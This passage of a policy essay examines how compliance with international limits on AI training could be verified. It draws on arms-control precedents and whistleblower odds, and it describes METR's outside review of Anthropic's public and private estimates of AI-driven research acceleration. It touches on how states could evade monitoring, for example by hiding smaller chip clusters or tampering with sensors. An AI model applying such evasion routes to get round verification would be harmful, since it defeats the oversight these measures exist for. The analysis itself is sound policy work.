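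Inspectors could tell that North Korea's declaration was false because its plutonium still showed when it had been separated. A data centre gives off heat and uses power only while its chips are running, and nobody has shown how to inspect one two years later and work out how much training it did. A verifier would have to collect the evidence at the time, through sensors, taps or recorded traffic, so the state would have to agree to monitoring before it has anything to hide.

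Iraq's growth medium is a more encouraging precedent, because inspectors worked from suppliers' records and did not have to catch anyone using it. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records could help in the same way. They would be less useful against a country that made its own chips, unless inspectors could also monitor its factories.

### Would insiders and spies be enough?

Insiders revealed both of the main Soviet deceptions. Some people might therefore prefer to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which already exist and don't require states to open their data centres. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, figures that exclude most of the staff who built and maintained the data centres.

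An agreement could also make whistleblowing easier. Employees could see what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in private and receive rewards for reporting violations. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 26%, compared with 2% if 20 people knew.

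The Soviet cases suggest that even these odds may be optimistic. Pasechnik defected 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, and the whaling biologists kept the true figures secret for longer. People who know about a violation also face similar pressures to keep quiet, so their decisions aren't independent.

The timing of a report matters more for AI because a prohibited training run might last only three months. In the example with 300 people, the chance of a report within 90 days is about 7%. A whistleblower who came forward two years later could still expose the false declaration, but the state would already have the model. As AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people may need to know about a violation.

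Intelligence has a different weakness, which is that other countries often can't check it. American and British officials were right to believe Pasechnik, but American analysts also believed Curveball, whose claims were false. A state falsely accused on secret evidence would struggle to clear itself, and a guilty one could dismiss true evidence as propaganda.

Human sources are more useful when combined with technical checks. A state that wanted to tamper with sensors or substitute altered chips would need engineers and technicians, any of whom could reveal it. Inspectors could also follow up a tip by visiting a site. Without a right to visit, governments that heard from a defector would be in much the same position as Britain and the United States in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik disclosed the Soviet biological weapons programme and they had no right to inspect its sites.

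### When less computation is enough

Another objection is that compute declarations measure the wrong thing, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. A threshold that covers dangerous models today may miss them later. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 32,000 chips to train in 90 days would take about 3,600 two years later. Satellites can probably find a hidden site with 32,000 chips, but probably not one with 3,600.

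Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They argue that verification could still cover the most advanced models, which need the most computation, and give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. States could gain more time by limiting chip production and perhaps some of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on research itself. Its impact statement warns that such work could also guide evaders.

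This is a reasonable defence of compute declarations as a temporary measure, but its value depends on how much time they buy, which may not be much. By October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, according to the research organisation METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. An accurate declaration of Anthropic's training compute would therefore not have revealed the acceleration.

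### An outside check on one company's report

METR's findings are also a rare example of outsiders testing an AI developer's account of itself. They concern a company rather than a state, and nothing in them suggests that Anthropic set out to deceive anyone. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This mattered because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at about that factor. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

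The private version of the report was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

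METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was close to its own estimate and may have been literally true, but it suggested a slower acceleration than the private evidence supported.

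METR could make this correction because Anthropic gave it unusual access between 12 August and 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed staff, but didn't use the unreleased models. Most of the team judged that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The correction was therefore an informed judgement, much less precise than a count of whales or an analysis of plutonium.

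Outsiders have to take much of METR's assessment of Anthropic on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where a removal mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) urged Congress to obtain the full report. He inferred that the hidden evidence strengthened the case, but readers without access can't check this.

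In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report and the company's policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

For an earlier review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they can't check it against the underlying data. For the later assessment, Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. A government with something to hide would use that power, so an agreement between rival states would have to specify in advance which records inspectors could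 demand and what they could tell the other parties.
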